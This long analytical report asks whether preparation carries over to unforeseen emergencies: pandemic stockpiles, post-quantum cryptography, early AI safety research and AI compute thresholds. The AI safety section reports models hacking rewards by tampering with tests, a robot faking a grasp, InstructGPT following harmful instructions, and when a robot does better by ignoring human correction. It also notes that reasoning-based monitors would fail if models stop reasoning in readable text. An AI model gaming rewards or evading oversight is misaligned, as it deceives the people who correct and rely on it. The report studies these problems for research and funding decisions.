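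Stockpiles of a remedy for one disease are little help in other emergencies. Britain's National Audit Office found that the government had spent £424 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu by 2013. Tamiflu blocks an enzyme that coronaviruses don't have, so it was no use against COVID-19. In the US, the New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of the national stockpile's budget, about $500 million a year, for most of the previous decade. Those vaccines target a bacterium and don't protect against viruses. Masks, which help against many airborne diseases, ran short within weeks of the pandemic's start.

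Buying anthrax vaccine may still have been worthwhile. If an anthrax attack had a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage, and the vaccine would prevent half of it, the expected benefit would be $500 million a year, about twice the cost. But a purchase this specialized has to be worth its price in the scenario it was made for, because it will probably be worth nothing in any other.

### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

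The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The US came first and Britain second. COVID-19 arrived within months, so researchers could check scores made without hindsight.

Studies mostly used a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. If preparedness saved lives, the coefficient should be negative, because countries with higher scores would have fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with COVID-19 deaths per million up to July 1, 2020. It found a weak correlation of 0.31 for the Global Health Security Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment of countries' health security. Both are positive, so countries that looked better prepared had, if anything, more deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI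 puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that, according to most published studies, the Index failed its first real test.

The correlation between countries' preparedness scores and their pandemic deaths depended heavily on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared Index scores with deaths per person in the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was none, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, with higher-scoring countries tending to have fewer deaths, as the Index's designers would have hoped. Even then, the scores accounted for only about 30% of the variation in deaths between countries, and the sample was small.

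One plausible explanation is that the virus reached rich, well-connected countries first. They also had older populations and counted deaths more carefully. Vaccines came later, and countries with strong health systems could distribute them quickly. If so, the later result may reflect wealth as much as preparation, since rich countries tend to score well. We can't tell from a correlation what would have happened to the same country with a lower score.

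The studies give only weak support for funding broad capacity and expecting good results in the first months of an emergency. They also give reason not to judge too early. Someone judging the Index in July 2020 would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from someone judging it a year later, and the same could happen with AI safety work judged soon after an incident.

### Quantum-resistant standards and AI

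Web browsers, banks and messaging apps rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact set up a secret key. The most common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that are very hard for ordinary computers but that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody is known to have built one, but spies can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them if one is ever built.

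In 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements, and it released the first three finished standards on August 13, 2024 (NIST, 2024). These post-quantum standards should resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

The emergency of December 2026 came from AI instead. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and did not say which algorithms were affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes advice from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The post-quantum standards depend on different mathematics and don't have these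 weaknesses, so they became the replacement.

People could move there because much of the work was already under way. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that ML-KEM, the standard for setting up keys, already works in most web servers and browsers and in the messaging apps Signal and iMessage. The standards for digital signatures, which prove who sent something, are less widespread. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US government had already brought forward its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own systems to take several more years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

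Without the standards, governments would have had to choose replacements in a hurry. NIST's process took eight years, and some of that time was useful for finding flaws in the candidates. One candidate, SIKE, had survived several rounds of review when researchers broke it in July 2022 with about an hour of computing on one processor core. A rushed choice in December 2026 could have moved the internet to a similarly weak scheme. Preparing was also expensive. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

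The preparation helped in a different emergency because it replaced the vulnerable part. RSA needs a substitute if anyone finds a fast way to break it, whether they use a quantum computer or an AI's new idea. Preparation aimed at the attacker's method would have helped much less. Export controls on quantum hardware, for example, would not have helped in December 2026.

It is too early to say how much harm the standards will prevent. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The methods are secret, so outside experts can't yet check which systems are safe. The AI discoveries were also only a partial surprise, because cryptographers have always known that somebody might find a better attack on RSA, though few planned for two AI companies to find weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months of each other.

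### Why the ability to switch may matter more than the algorithm

A few days earlier, the new standards had come under attack themselves. Two of them, ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA, depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking either standard means solving problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given spot. Both use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the standards faster and more compact but might also help an attacker.

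On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why it doesn't break the standards. Take a lattice made of k components, each of size n. If k stays fixed, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly as

n^(c × log n)

where c is a constant that depends on k. For very large n, this is far fewer steps than the best earlier attacks need, but the constant matters for the sizes people use. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²).

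| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |

The new attack has an advantage only in the last row, where both numbers are far too large for either attack to be practical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so they never reach the values of n where the new attack has an advantage. The Review Group estimates that even against the weakest versions, the real attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

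Even so, the Review Group expects the attack to improve soon. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards, while Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run. Confidence in the standards' resistance to quantum computers, the threat they were written for, had therefore fallen slightly just before they became protection against a different threat. The group still recommends moving to them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

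An organization can't know which cryptographic algorithm will fail next, but it can make any of them easier to replace, which engineers call crypto-agility. If a company's algorithm has a 5% chance of failing in the next decade and would take five years to replace, the company's expected exposure is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 years. A second company's algorithm might be twice as likely to fail in that decade, at 10%, but take only six months to replace. Its expected exposure would be 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 years, a fifth as much.

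To switch quickly, a company has to know where it uses each algorithm, much as OpenAI needed a list of every running copy of its models in July. It has to deal with equipment that can't accept updates. Companies also need alternatives to switch to, so the Review Group wants NIST to approve more systems with different designs, even if they are less efficient. The group also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes from different branches of mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

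Agility can't protect messages that a spy has already copied. Switching also creates chances for error, and Ryan warned companies already using the lattice standards that replacing those standards in a hurry was riskier than the new attack. His warning doesn't conflict with the government's call for speed, which concerned systems that still use the older cryptography.

AI laboratories could use the same idea. Software that monitors agents through their written reasoning, for example, will stop working if future models reason in some other form. A laboratory could list the safeguards that depend on readable reasoning and practice using substitutes before it needs them.

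### Features of the preparation that transferred

| Preparation | What it was tied to | Regular use beforehand | Transfer | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British influenza studies | Questions common to most respiratory epidemics | Some, on seasonal influenza and Zika | Good, with one failure | Probably similar studies, but later |
| ISARIC protocol | Any severe new infection | Unclear | Good | Slower, less uniform data |
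| Spike research | A family of viruses | Laboratory research | Good | Vaccines, but probably slower or weaker ones |
| British influenza plan | Beliefs about one disease | Little | Poor | Unclear |
| Tamiflu and anthrax vaccine | One disease each | Tamiflu in 2009 | None | Little difference to COVID-19 |
| Post-quantum standards | The part that needed replacing | Growing since 2024 | Good so far | A rushed choice of replacements |

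The clearest pattern is that preparation helped in a new emergency when it dealt with something the old and new emergencies shared. Sometimes they shared a task, such as testing a drug. In the spike research, the shared feature was a biological structure, and in cryptography it was a vulnerable component. Preparation didn't have to be general to transfer. The MERS research was highly specialized, yet it helped more against COVID-19 than many broad plans did.

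Regular use seems to have helped too. Researchers ran the influenza model on the 2017–2018 season, and the pregnancy study's reporting system had already tracked exposure to Zika. Routine use shows people when software is out of date or a partner has lost interest. A laboratory might get the same benefit by using its emergency monitoring tools in everyday research.

The blood-sample study adds that preparation shouldn't depend on anything the emergency is likely to interrupt. An AI safety group that relies on one company's model to investigate accidents could lose access to that model during an accident involving it.

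These cases make specialized work look a little better in the invented example. With constant returns, project C (general capacity) beat an even split between the specialized projects A and B only in the unlisted future, by 4 to 1. If that future resembles scenario 1 as closely as COVID-19 resembled MERS, A might score 5 there instead of 1, which would raise the split's score to 3. A funder comparing specialized projects should therefore ask which of them would also help in similar futures.

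This evidence comes from a handful of cases, mostly chosen because they are famous. Successes are more likely to get written up, often by the people responsible for them, and many preparations that helped nobody have left no record. The surprises were also fairly mild. COVID-19 was caused by a respiratory virus, as planners had expected, and the AI discoveries threatened cryptography that was already due for replacement. We can learn little from these cases about emergencies of a new kind, which may share no task or part with earlier ones, and even a long record of success would not show what happens in the far future.

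The dormant studies are less open to this bias than the other successes, since the list existed before the emergency and the teams reported the failure along with the rest. Funders of AI safety could collect the same kind of evidence by recording what each grant is for and which other uses they expect, then reviewing the whole list after every major surprise, including the grants that turned out to be useless.

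## Which early AI safety research was still useful for large language models?

AI safety has had a large surprise of its own, which is another test of whether earlier research carries over. Before about 2021, few researchers expected advanced AI to grow out of programs that predict text. Most pictured a robot or game player that learns by trial and error to get a high score, or an ideal reasoner designed from first principles. Language models then became the leading approach instead, and researchers learned which of their older ideas still applied.

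We can judge these ideas with the same questions as the dormant influenza studies, but we also have to ask whether the research could hasten dangerous AI. The influenza studies didn't raise this concern because a telephone survey can't hasten a pandemic. Research that makes AI work better may bring dangerous AI sooner, so it can do harm even if it transfers well.

### Reward hacking and the 2016 agenda

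In 2016 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It used the example of a cleaning robot to describe problems that researchers could already study in small experiments. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it is slower, or try something disastrous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might behave well in an office but badly in a factory. People might have time to check only a little of its work. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might shut off its cameras, a form of reward hacking.

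The agenda assumed an agent that acts in the world and learns from a numerical reward. Early chat assistants took few actions, but companies now train language models on tasks with automatic checks. A model rewarded for passing software tests may tamper with the tests. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 essay, cites OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models that hacked their rewards. Reward hacking also played a part in the Hugging Face attack.

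This idea transferred because a score can differ from what people meant it to measure, whether the system trained to raise it mops floors or writes code. The worry about checking only part of a system's work, which the agenda called scalable oversight, lasted for a similar reason, and Anthropic has a team working on it. Researchers seem to have made less use of proposals for limiting a robot's side effects or keeping its experiments safe, although agents that can delete files and send email may make both problems important again.

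The agenda described the problem but didn't solve it, and OpenAI's agents were still cheating ten years after it came out. It gave researchers a shared name for the problem and some simple experiments to build on, but somebody would probably have noticed it anyway once coding models began to tamper with their tests.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. A person and a robot play a game with a shared reward that only the person knows. The robot can do well only by finding out what the person wants, so it has a reason to watch and ask questions. The person has a reason to teach, which may mean acting differently than they would alone.

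The same group later used this idea to explain why a robot might let someone switch it off. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an action has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it first gives a person who knows whether the action would do harm the chance to stop it, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot gains 3 by deferring, for the same reason that a landowner gains by waiting for information.

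If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 7 − 10e. When e is above 30%, the robot does better by ignoring the person. A robot already certain that the action is good also gains nothing by asking. The argument therefore works only if the robot stays unsure of the goal and the person is a fairly good judge of it.

In the theory, a robot keeps a list of possible goals, gives each a probability and plans accordingly. The usual ways of training language models don't create such an explicit list. The theory also assumed that the person has a definite goal to discover. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors compared a model's answers and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there wasn't a single set of preferences to find.

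Language model developers use half of the idea, inferring what people want from the choices they make. They mostly dropped the other half, the machine's uncertainty about what people want, which was meant to make it accept correction. The standard method turns people's choices into a single scoring program and trains the model to score highly, and nothing built into the method makes the model allow for the score being wrong.

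### Reasoning in readable text

Several proposals from 2018 called for AI systems to reason in ordinary language so that people could check their reasoning. One was debate between two AIs. Another was iterated amplification, in which an AI system splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of itself, and combines the answers. A person who can't check the final answer may still be able to check a single step.

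Both proposals assumed an AI that was good with language, so they were closer to today's systems than most early work was. But researchers expected to impose the structure themselves. Modern reasoning models instead write one long chain of thought, and companies adopted this approach mainly because it produces better answers.

The reasoning text was also useful for safety, since OpenAI's software for monitoring its agents relies on it. In the discussion under *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), an essay on how safety researchers sped up AI, Sam Marks of Anthropic names readable reasoning as one respect in which things went better than they could have. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, replies that most such good news was luck. Luck seems a fair description here, since language models would probably have reasoned in text even if nobody had proposed it for safety. The early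 work mainly gave researchers ideas about what to do with the text.

Some people tried to keep step-by-step reasoning quiet because it also makes models more capable. Ngo reports that the independent researcher Janus knew about it more than a year before it became widespread, and apparently avoided publicizing it. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI urged EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, to do the same, but now doubts that this made a difference and might not do it again. The discovery was easy enough that others soon made it, so keeping quiet could delay its spread only briefly.

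### Human feedback, from backflips to chat assistants

Some goals are easy to recognize but hard to write down. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better attempt in each. A program learned to predict those choices and scored the robot's attempts, and the robot practiced to raise its score. The training took about 900 choices, less than an hour of the person's time. In another test, a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the ball.

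The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began with robots and video games. The same researchers deliberately moved it to language, having guessed before most of their colleagues that language models were the right kind of AI to work on. Christiano says in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that he tried a version with language models in mid-2017, but it didn't work well enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year with an even stronger belief that language was the place to study safety, and his team finished its first project in 2019. Christiano's schedule had been about 2.5 times too optimistic.

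OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) shows how the method works in a language model. It was built from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT began the story.

To train it, about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score. If one answer scores r₁ and another r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

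1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points means 88%. The team adjusted the scores to make the contractors' real choices as likely as possible under this formula.

Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and training pushed it to raise this quantity:

score − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

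The old probability comes from the model trained only to imitate examples, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that model. Without the penalty, the new model would be freer to find odd answers that the reward model overrates, which is another case of reward hacking. The penalty limits this but doesn't remove the cause. The team also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because training on human feedback alone had made the model worse at several standard tests.

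The contractors then compared InstructGPT's answers with those of other models.

| Alternative | How often evaluators preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with well-chosen examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained only to imitate good answers | 73% |

In the best-known result, evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the human-feedback stage used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

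InstructGPT also made up information less often on tasks where it was supposed to use only the text provided (21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3). But it was no less biased than GPT-3, and it produced more toxic text when a user asked it to be as biased as possible. It usually followed harmful instructions. The method had made the model more obedient, which helps safety only if the user means well.

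Developers have since replaced much of the original technique but kept the basic idea of training on judgments about which answers are better. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper about adapting models to other languages, reviews methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains the model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Another method needs only a label marking a single answer as good or bad. Anthropic replaced some of the human raters with AI.

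### Did human feedback speed up AI?

Christiano defends this work as a first step. More ambitious methods, such as debate, also require AI to learn from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. It is hard to interest people in the deeper flaws of a method that nobody has built, and some of those flaws may turn out not to matter. By building the simple version, researchers also learn which other work they can skip. Christiano thinks much of the older safety research was needed only if learning from people took far too much data.

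He accepts that the method made AI more profitable, but thinks the effect was small. In his view, imitating good examples works nearly as well, and others would soon have developed human feedback. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He assumes that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, and 0.3% of four years is about four days.

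Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared, objected that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, because the public hadn't noticed how good the models already were. He also warned against giving each cause of the AI boom full credit for it. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and Microsoft's money were all necessary too, so this would count the same boom many times.

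They ended up closer than this suggests. If total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, as Habryka estimated, then $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two.

Ngo disputes the claim that imitation would have done nearly as well, and cites the InstructGPT result. He describes the 175-billion-parameter model in that comparison as one that had already learned from examples, but the sentence he quotes is about plain GPT-3. InstructGPT learned from both examples and human feedback, so the quoted result doesn't show how much the feedback alone helped. The 73% in the table compares the version with human feedback to the version that only imitated, and it supports Ngo. Evaluators clearly preferred the version with feedback, though they may often have preferred it only slightly.

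Beth Barnes, who founded METR, suggested that the model might have learned to please those specific contractors. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, which answers part of the objection, but those contractors were not the customers who had written the prompts. Ngo later conceded that correcting for this kind of effect could greatly reduce the apparent hundredfold advantage in size.

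Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had expected human feedback to fail because it seemed too easy, but he said of DeepMind's early chat model Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This is one executive's recollection, but it is stronger evidence because he had doubted the method.

The claim that someone else would have done it anyway is also weaker than it looks. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model, and then led the work on Sparrow. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Ngo argues that at all three companies, people who said they were working on safety made language models bigger and then added human feedback. If each went ahead because the others would, they were using the argument to excuse a race they were creating together. But we can't infer from who got there first how long ordinary engineers would have taken. The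 recipe was cheap, and companies had strong reasons to look for it.

Christiano also argued that slow progress now could mean faster and more dangerous progress later, once people noticed what AI could do and spent the money all at once. He would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. Ngo replies that safety researchers used this argument to justify speeding up one input after another, including investment, algorithms and public awareness, until little remained that could slow progress later. Marks, who defends human feedback, agrees that these arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. Another commenter still thinks they have some merit, because AI that improves its own software would do so more slowly with fewer chips.

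Even so, Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is confident, though, that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intended shouldn't have great power. He softened his view of human feedback after learning that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised a later paper on it, writing that the research might have been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. It then emerged that Yudkowsky was mainly pleased that the team had measured how the method breaks down when training pushes too hard on the reward.

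Marks says he would have made Christiano's choices, so for him the question is whether the research made things worse. He thinks current AI systems could do much more damage than they do but mostly refrain. He also gives a scientific reason for starting with the simple method. If researchers had tried debate first and it had worked, they wouldn't have known whether the arguments had helped or the human judgments alone had been enough. Ngo replies that the promised next step mostly never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more of the judging to AI.

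Estimates of the total effect range from days to years, partly because they count different things.

| What sped up AI | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks | Christiano |
| Everything the AI safety community did | At most two to four years | A commenter on Ngo's essay |

None of these is a measurement. The first is relevant to whether Christiano should have taken the job, but a foundation that supports a whole field should care more about the last. If human feedback sped up AI development by two weeks, better-behaved models and a basis for further research were probably worth it. They probably weren't if it sped up development by two years, unless those years would have been wasted anyway. There is good evidence that the method improved AI products and that better products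 attracted money, but it doesn't settle whether the speedup was closer to weeks or years.

### Agent theory and work that fails gracefully

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mostly avoided this problem by working on mathematics. Its researchers wanted to know how an ideal agent should make decisions, reason about itself and trust its successors. They thought people who didn't understand these questions had little chance of building a safe AI.

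One of their results concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can also prove the statement. So a proof that both FairBots cooperate does exist.

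This theory transferred badly to language models, at least in its original form. A language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read its plans from them the way one FairBot reads another's code. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues, in what it presents as an outsider's opinion, that agent theory went wrong by giving its agents too much computing power and letting them inspect each other's code, while real agents have limited time to act.

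Some of the questions have remained more useful than the proofs. A commenter on Ngo's essay lists papers on whether language models have consistent preferences, whether their forecasts contradict one another, and how training in a twin prisoner's dilemma changes a model's views on decision theory. These papers study the old questions experimentally, but none provides a method that a laboratory depends on to keep a model safe.

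Critics conclude that the work has produced little. Some think intelligence is too messy for an elegant theory, so any theory simple enough to prove things about will leave out what matters. An early contributor to the field enjoys the work as mathematics but sees little connection between it and the AI that companies are building.

Defenders answer that physics and biology also looked messy before Newton and Darwin. Very few people have tried to find such a theory, compared with the thousands who improve neural networks. Ngo thinks agent theory is going very well. He hopes to use it to make ordinary neural networks safe, whereas MIRI originally hoped to build AI from the theory. He adds that other scientists can take decades to recognize a breakthrough. This is true of some breakthroughs, but many ideas that went unrecognized for decades never led anywhere, so a funder can't treat slow recognition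 as a sign of promise.

Ngo also argues that MIRI's plan failed gracefully, meaning that its failure left the world about where it would have been if nobody had tried, apart from the money and time spent. MIRI wanted to understand agents before building them, and its failure to do so left behind some unusual mathematics. OpenAI's researchers built models first, hoping to understand them later, and the models were already on the market when that understanding fell short.

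MIRI seems to have hoped at one time to build advanced AI itself, which would have been a dangerous project for a small group. Its plan failed gracefully partly because it failed early, and success in the mathematics might have led to a riskier stage. Talented people also spent years on the work, and some of them might have done something more useful.

Research that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth funding if it does no harm when it fails. Suppose, with made-up figures, that agent theory has a 15% chance of producing 10 units of benefit and does no harm, so its expected value is 1.5. A more practical project has a 60% chance of producing 10 units but speeds up AI whether or not it succeeds, so its expected value is 6 minus the harm from that speedup. If that harm is greater than 4.5, a funder could agree with the critics that agent theory will probably fail and still prefer it.

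### Usefulness and benefit are separate scores

| Research | Use for language models by 2026 | Mostly dropped | Likely effect on the speed of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Very high | Some of the human raters and reward models | Faster, by a disputed amount |
| 2016 agenda | High for describing problems, lower for fixing them | Remedies for physical robots | Small |
| Readable reasoning | High for monitoring | Splitting questions among copies | Faster, but mostly through companies' own work |
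| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Low | The machine's uncertainty about its goal | Small |
| Agent theory | Low so far | Agents that can read each other's code | Small |

Research stayed useful when it made few assumptions about how an AI works inside. Learning from human feedback requires only outputs that people can compare, and reward hacking can occur whenever a system is optimized for a score. Agent theory and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning relied on many assumptions about how the machine would reason, most of which were wrong for language models. Methods were also more likely to stay useful when the same researchers kept applying them to newer systems, as Christiano and Irving did.

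Human feedback and step-by-step reasoning may have done harm because they made models better at what customers wanted and were cheap for any company to copy. The 2016 agenda shows that research can be useful without improving products, since naming reward hacking didn't give anyone something to sell. But it is hard to avoid helping products altogether. Marks points out that many of the most visible faults in AI products are safety faults, so fixing them will usually help sales.

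To look for the overlap, a funder can check whether a safety score rises as models become more capable in general. According to a commenter on Ngo's essay, an earlier study, *Safetywashing*, found a strong correlation with general capability for about half of the safety benchmarks it tested, including some based on human preferences. A high correlation suggests that companies will improve the score anyway, which is a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that research on the benchmark speeds up AI.

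A funder could therefore ask how much of each proposal would still be useful if the kind of AI changed, and whether a company with no interest in safety would pay for it. The most attractive work is work that would still be useful and that no such company would fund. Tests for unfamiliar failures are one likely example. If a company would pay for the work, the funder needs a specific reason to do it sooner, such as later safety research that can't start without it.

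Funders would also have to reward people for holding back, which is difficult because those people have no results to show. Jan Kulveit describes a retreat in early 2023 where members of his Prague research group discussed how to make language models better at acting on their own. They decided not to write the ideas up and went back to theory. Publishing might have made the group larger and better known. Instead, it struggled for some time to keep staff and raise money, although its funding has grown in 2026.

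## Which AI rules and institutions still worked when the technology changed?

Few researchers will hold back results as Kulveit's group did, so much of the work of limiting dangerous AI falls to governments. In 2023 and 2024, governments wrote rules based on the size of a model's training run and set up institutes to test new models. The US also had a 2018 export law meant to keep sensitive technology away from rivals. By 2026, AI had changed enough to test whether the rules, the institutes and the export law still worked.

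### How to count a training run

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

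Nobody counts the operations one by one. The usual estimate for a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nine times the European threshold and just under the American one.

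After training, answering a question takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The same model can write a 500-token answer with about 5 × 10^14 operations, but it uses about 100 times as many operations if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning may make the answer much better, but it doesn't change the training count. Two billion of these long answers would take more computation than the training did, and none of it would count toward either threshold.

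DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provided an early example. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. With comparatively little extra training, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason at length and released the result as R1 in January 2025. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 80% on a competition mathematics exam, up from V3's 39% and about level with OpenAI's o1. A regulator looking only at training computation would have had no reason to examine R1. Xavier, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), concludes that rules based only on training scale are likely to be incomplete.

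A fixed threshold can also become too low. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put the leading models at about 10^27 and said the rule could burden smaller developers. Sacks and Xavier could both be right, because the same threshold can cover large models with ordinary abilities and miss smaller ones that reason for a long time.

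### What lawmakers did about the threshold

President Trump canceled Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, so the federal threshold was never tested on the models of 2026. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that also uses the 10^26 threshold.

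SB 53 addresses part of the problem. It counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The EU also counts fine-tuning, along with the computation used to create synthetic training data. A company that uses a lot of computation to teach a model to reason therefore moves closer to the threshold. But neither law counts the computation used when customers run the model, and R1 would have stayed well below both thresholds.

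Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some other state bills base their thresholds on spending instead. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. As chips get cheaper, the same $5 million pays for more computation, so this threshold becomes more lenient unless lawmakers lower it.

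How easily officials can correct a threshold may matter more than where they first set it. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds. California lawmakers considered letting the attorney general update SB 53's definitions but left that power out. Instead, the state's technology department gives the legislature nonbinding advice once a year, with its first report due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California.

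The slower method makes it harder for one official to extend the law to a disfavored company, but it also gives errors more time to spread. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. They warn that lawmakers can entrench a poor rule if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they act too late. SB 53 addresses this by requiring companies to disclose more, so that later lawmakers have better evidence.

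The best defense of a compute threshold is that it is only a first filter. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the yearly review must consider, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute meets all of these criteria fairly well. A test of hacking skill may be more relevant, but nobody can run it before the model is trained.

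Suppose, with made-up figures, that developers release 1,000 models a year and ten are dangerous. A threshold selects 20 for full testing, including eight of the dangerous ones. If each test costs $1 million, the government spends $20 million instead of $1 billion and misses two dangerous models. If smaller models then improve and only four of the ten dangerous ones are above the threshold, the government saves just as much money but misses six. The threshold is still reasonable only if regulators have another way to find those six and actually examine the models above it.

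SB 53 is weak on that last point. It doesn't prescribe particular standards, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Developers only have to say whether and how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. State officials' recommendations in November 2026 included baseline standards for all AI developers and independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). With these changes, less would depend on where the threshold was.

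### Testing institutes under new governments

Specialists can change their tests when AI changes. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under a Conservative government, and the US opened its own at the standards agency NIST in early 2024.

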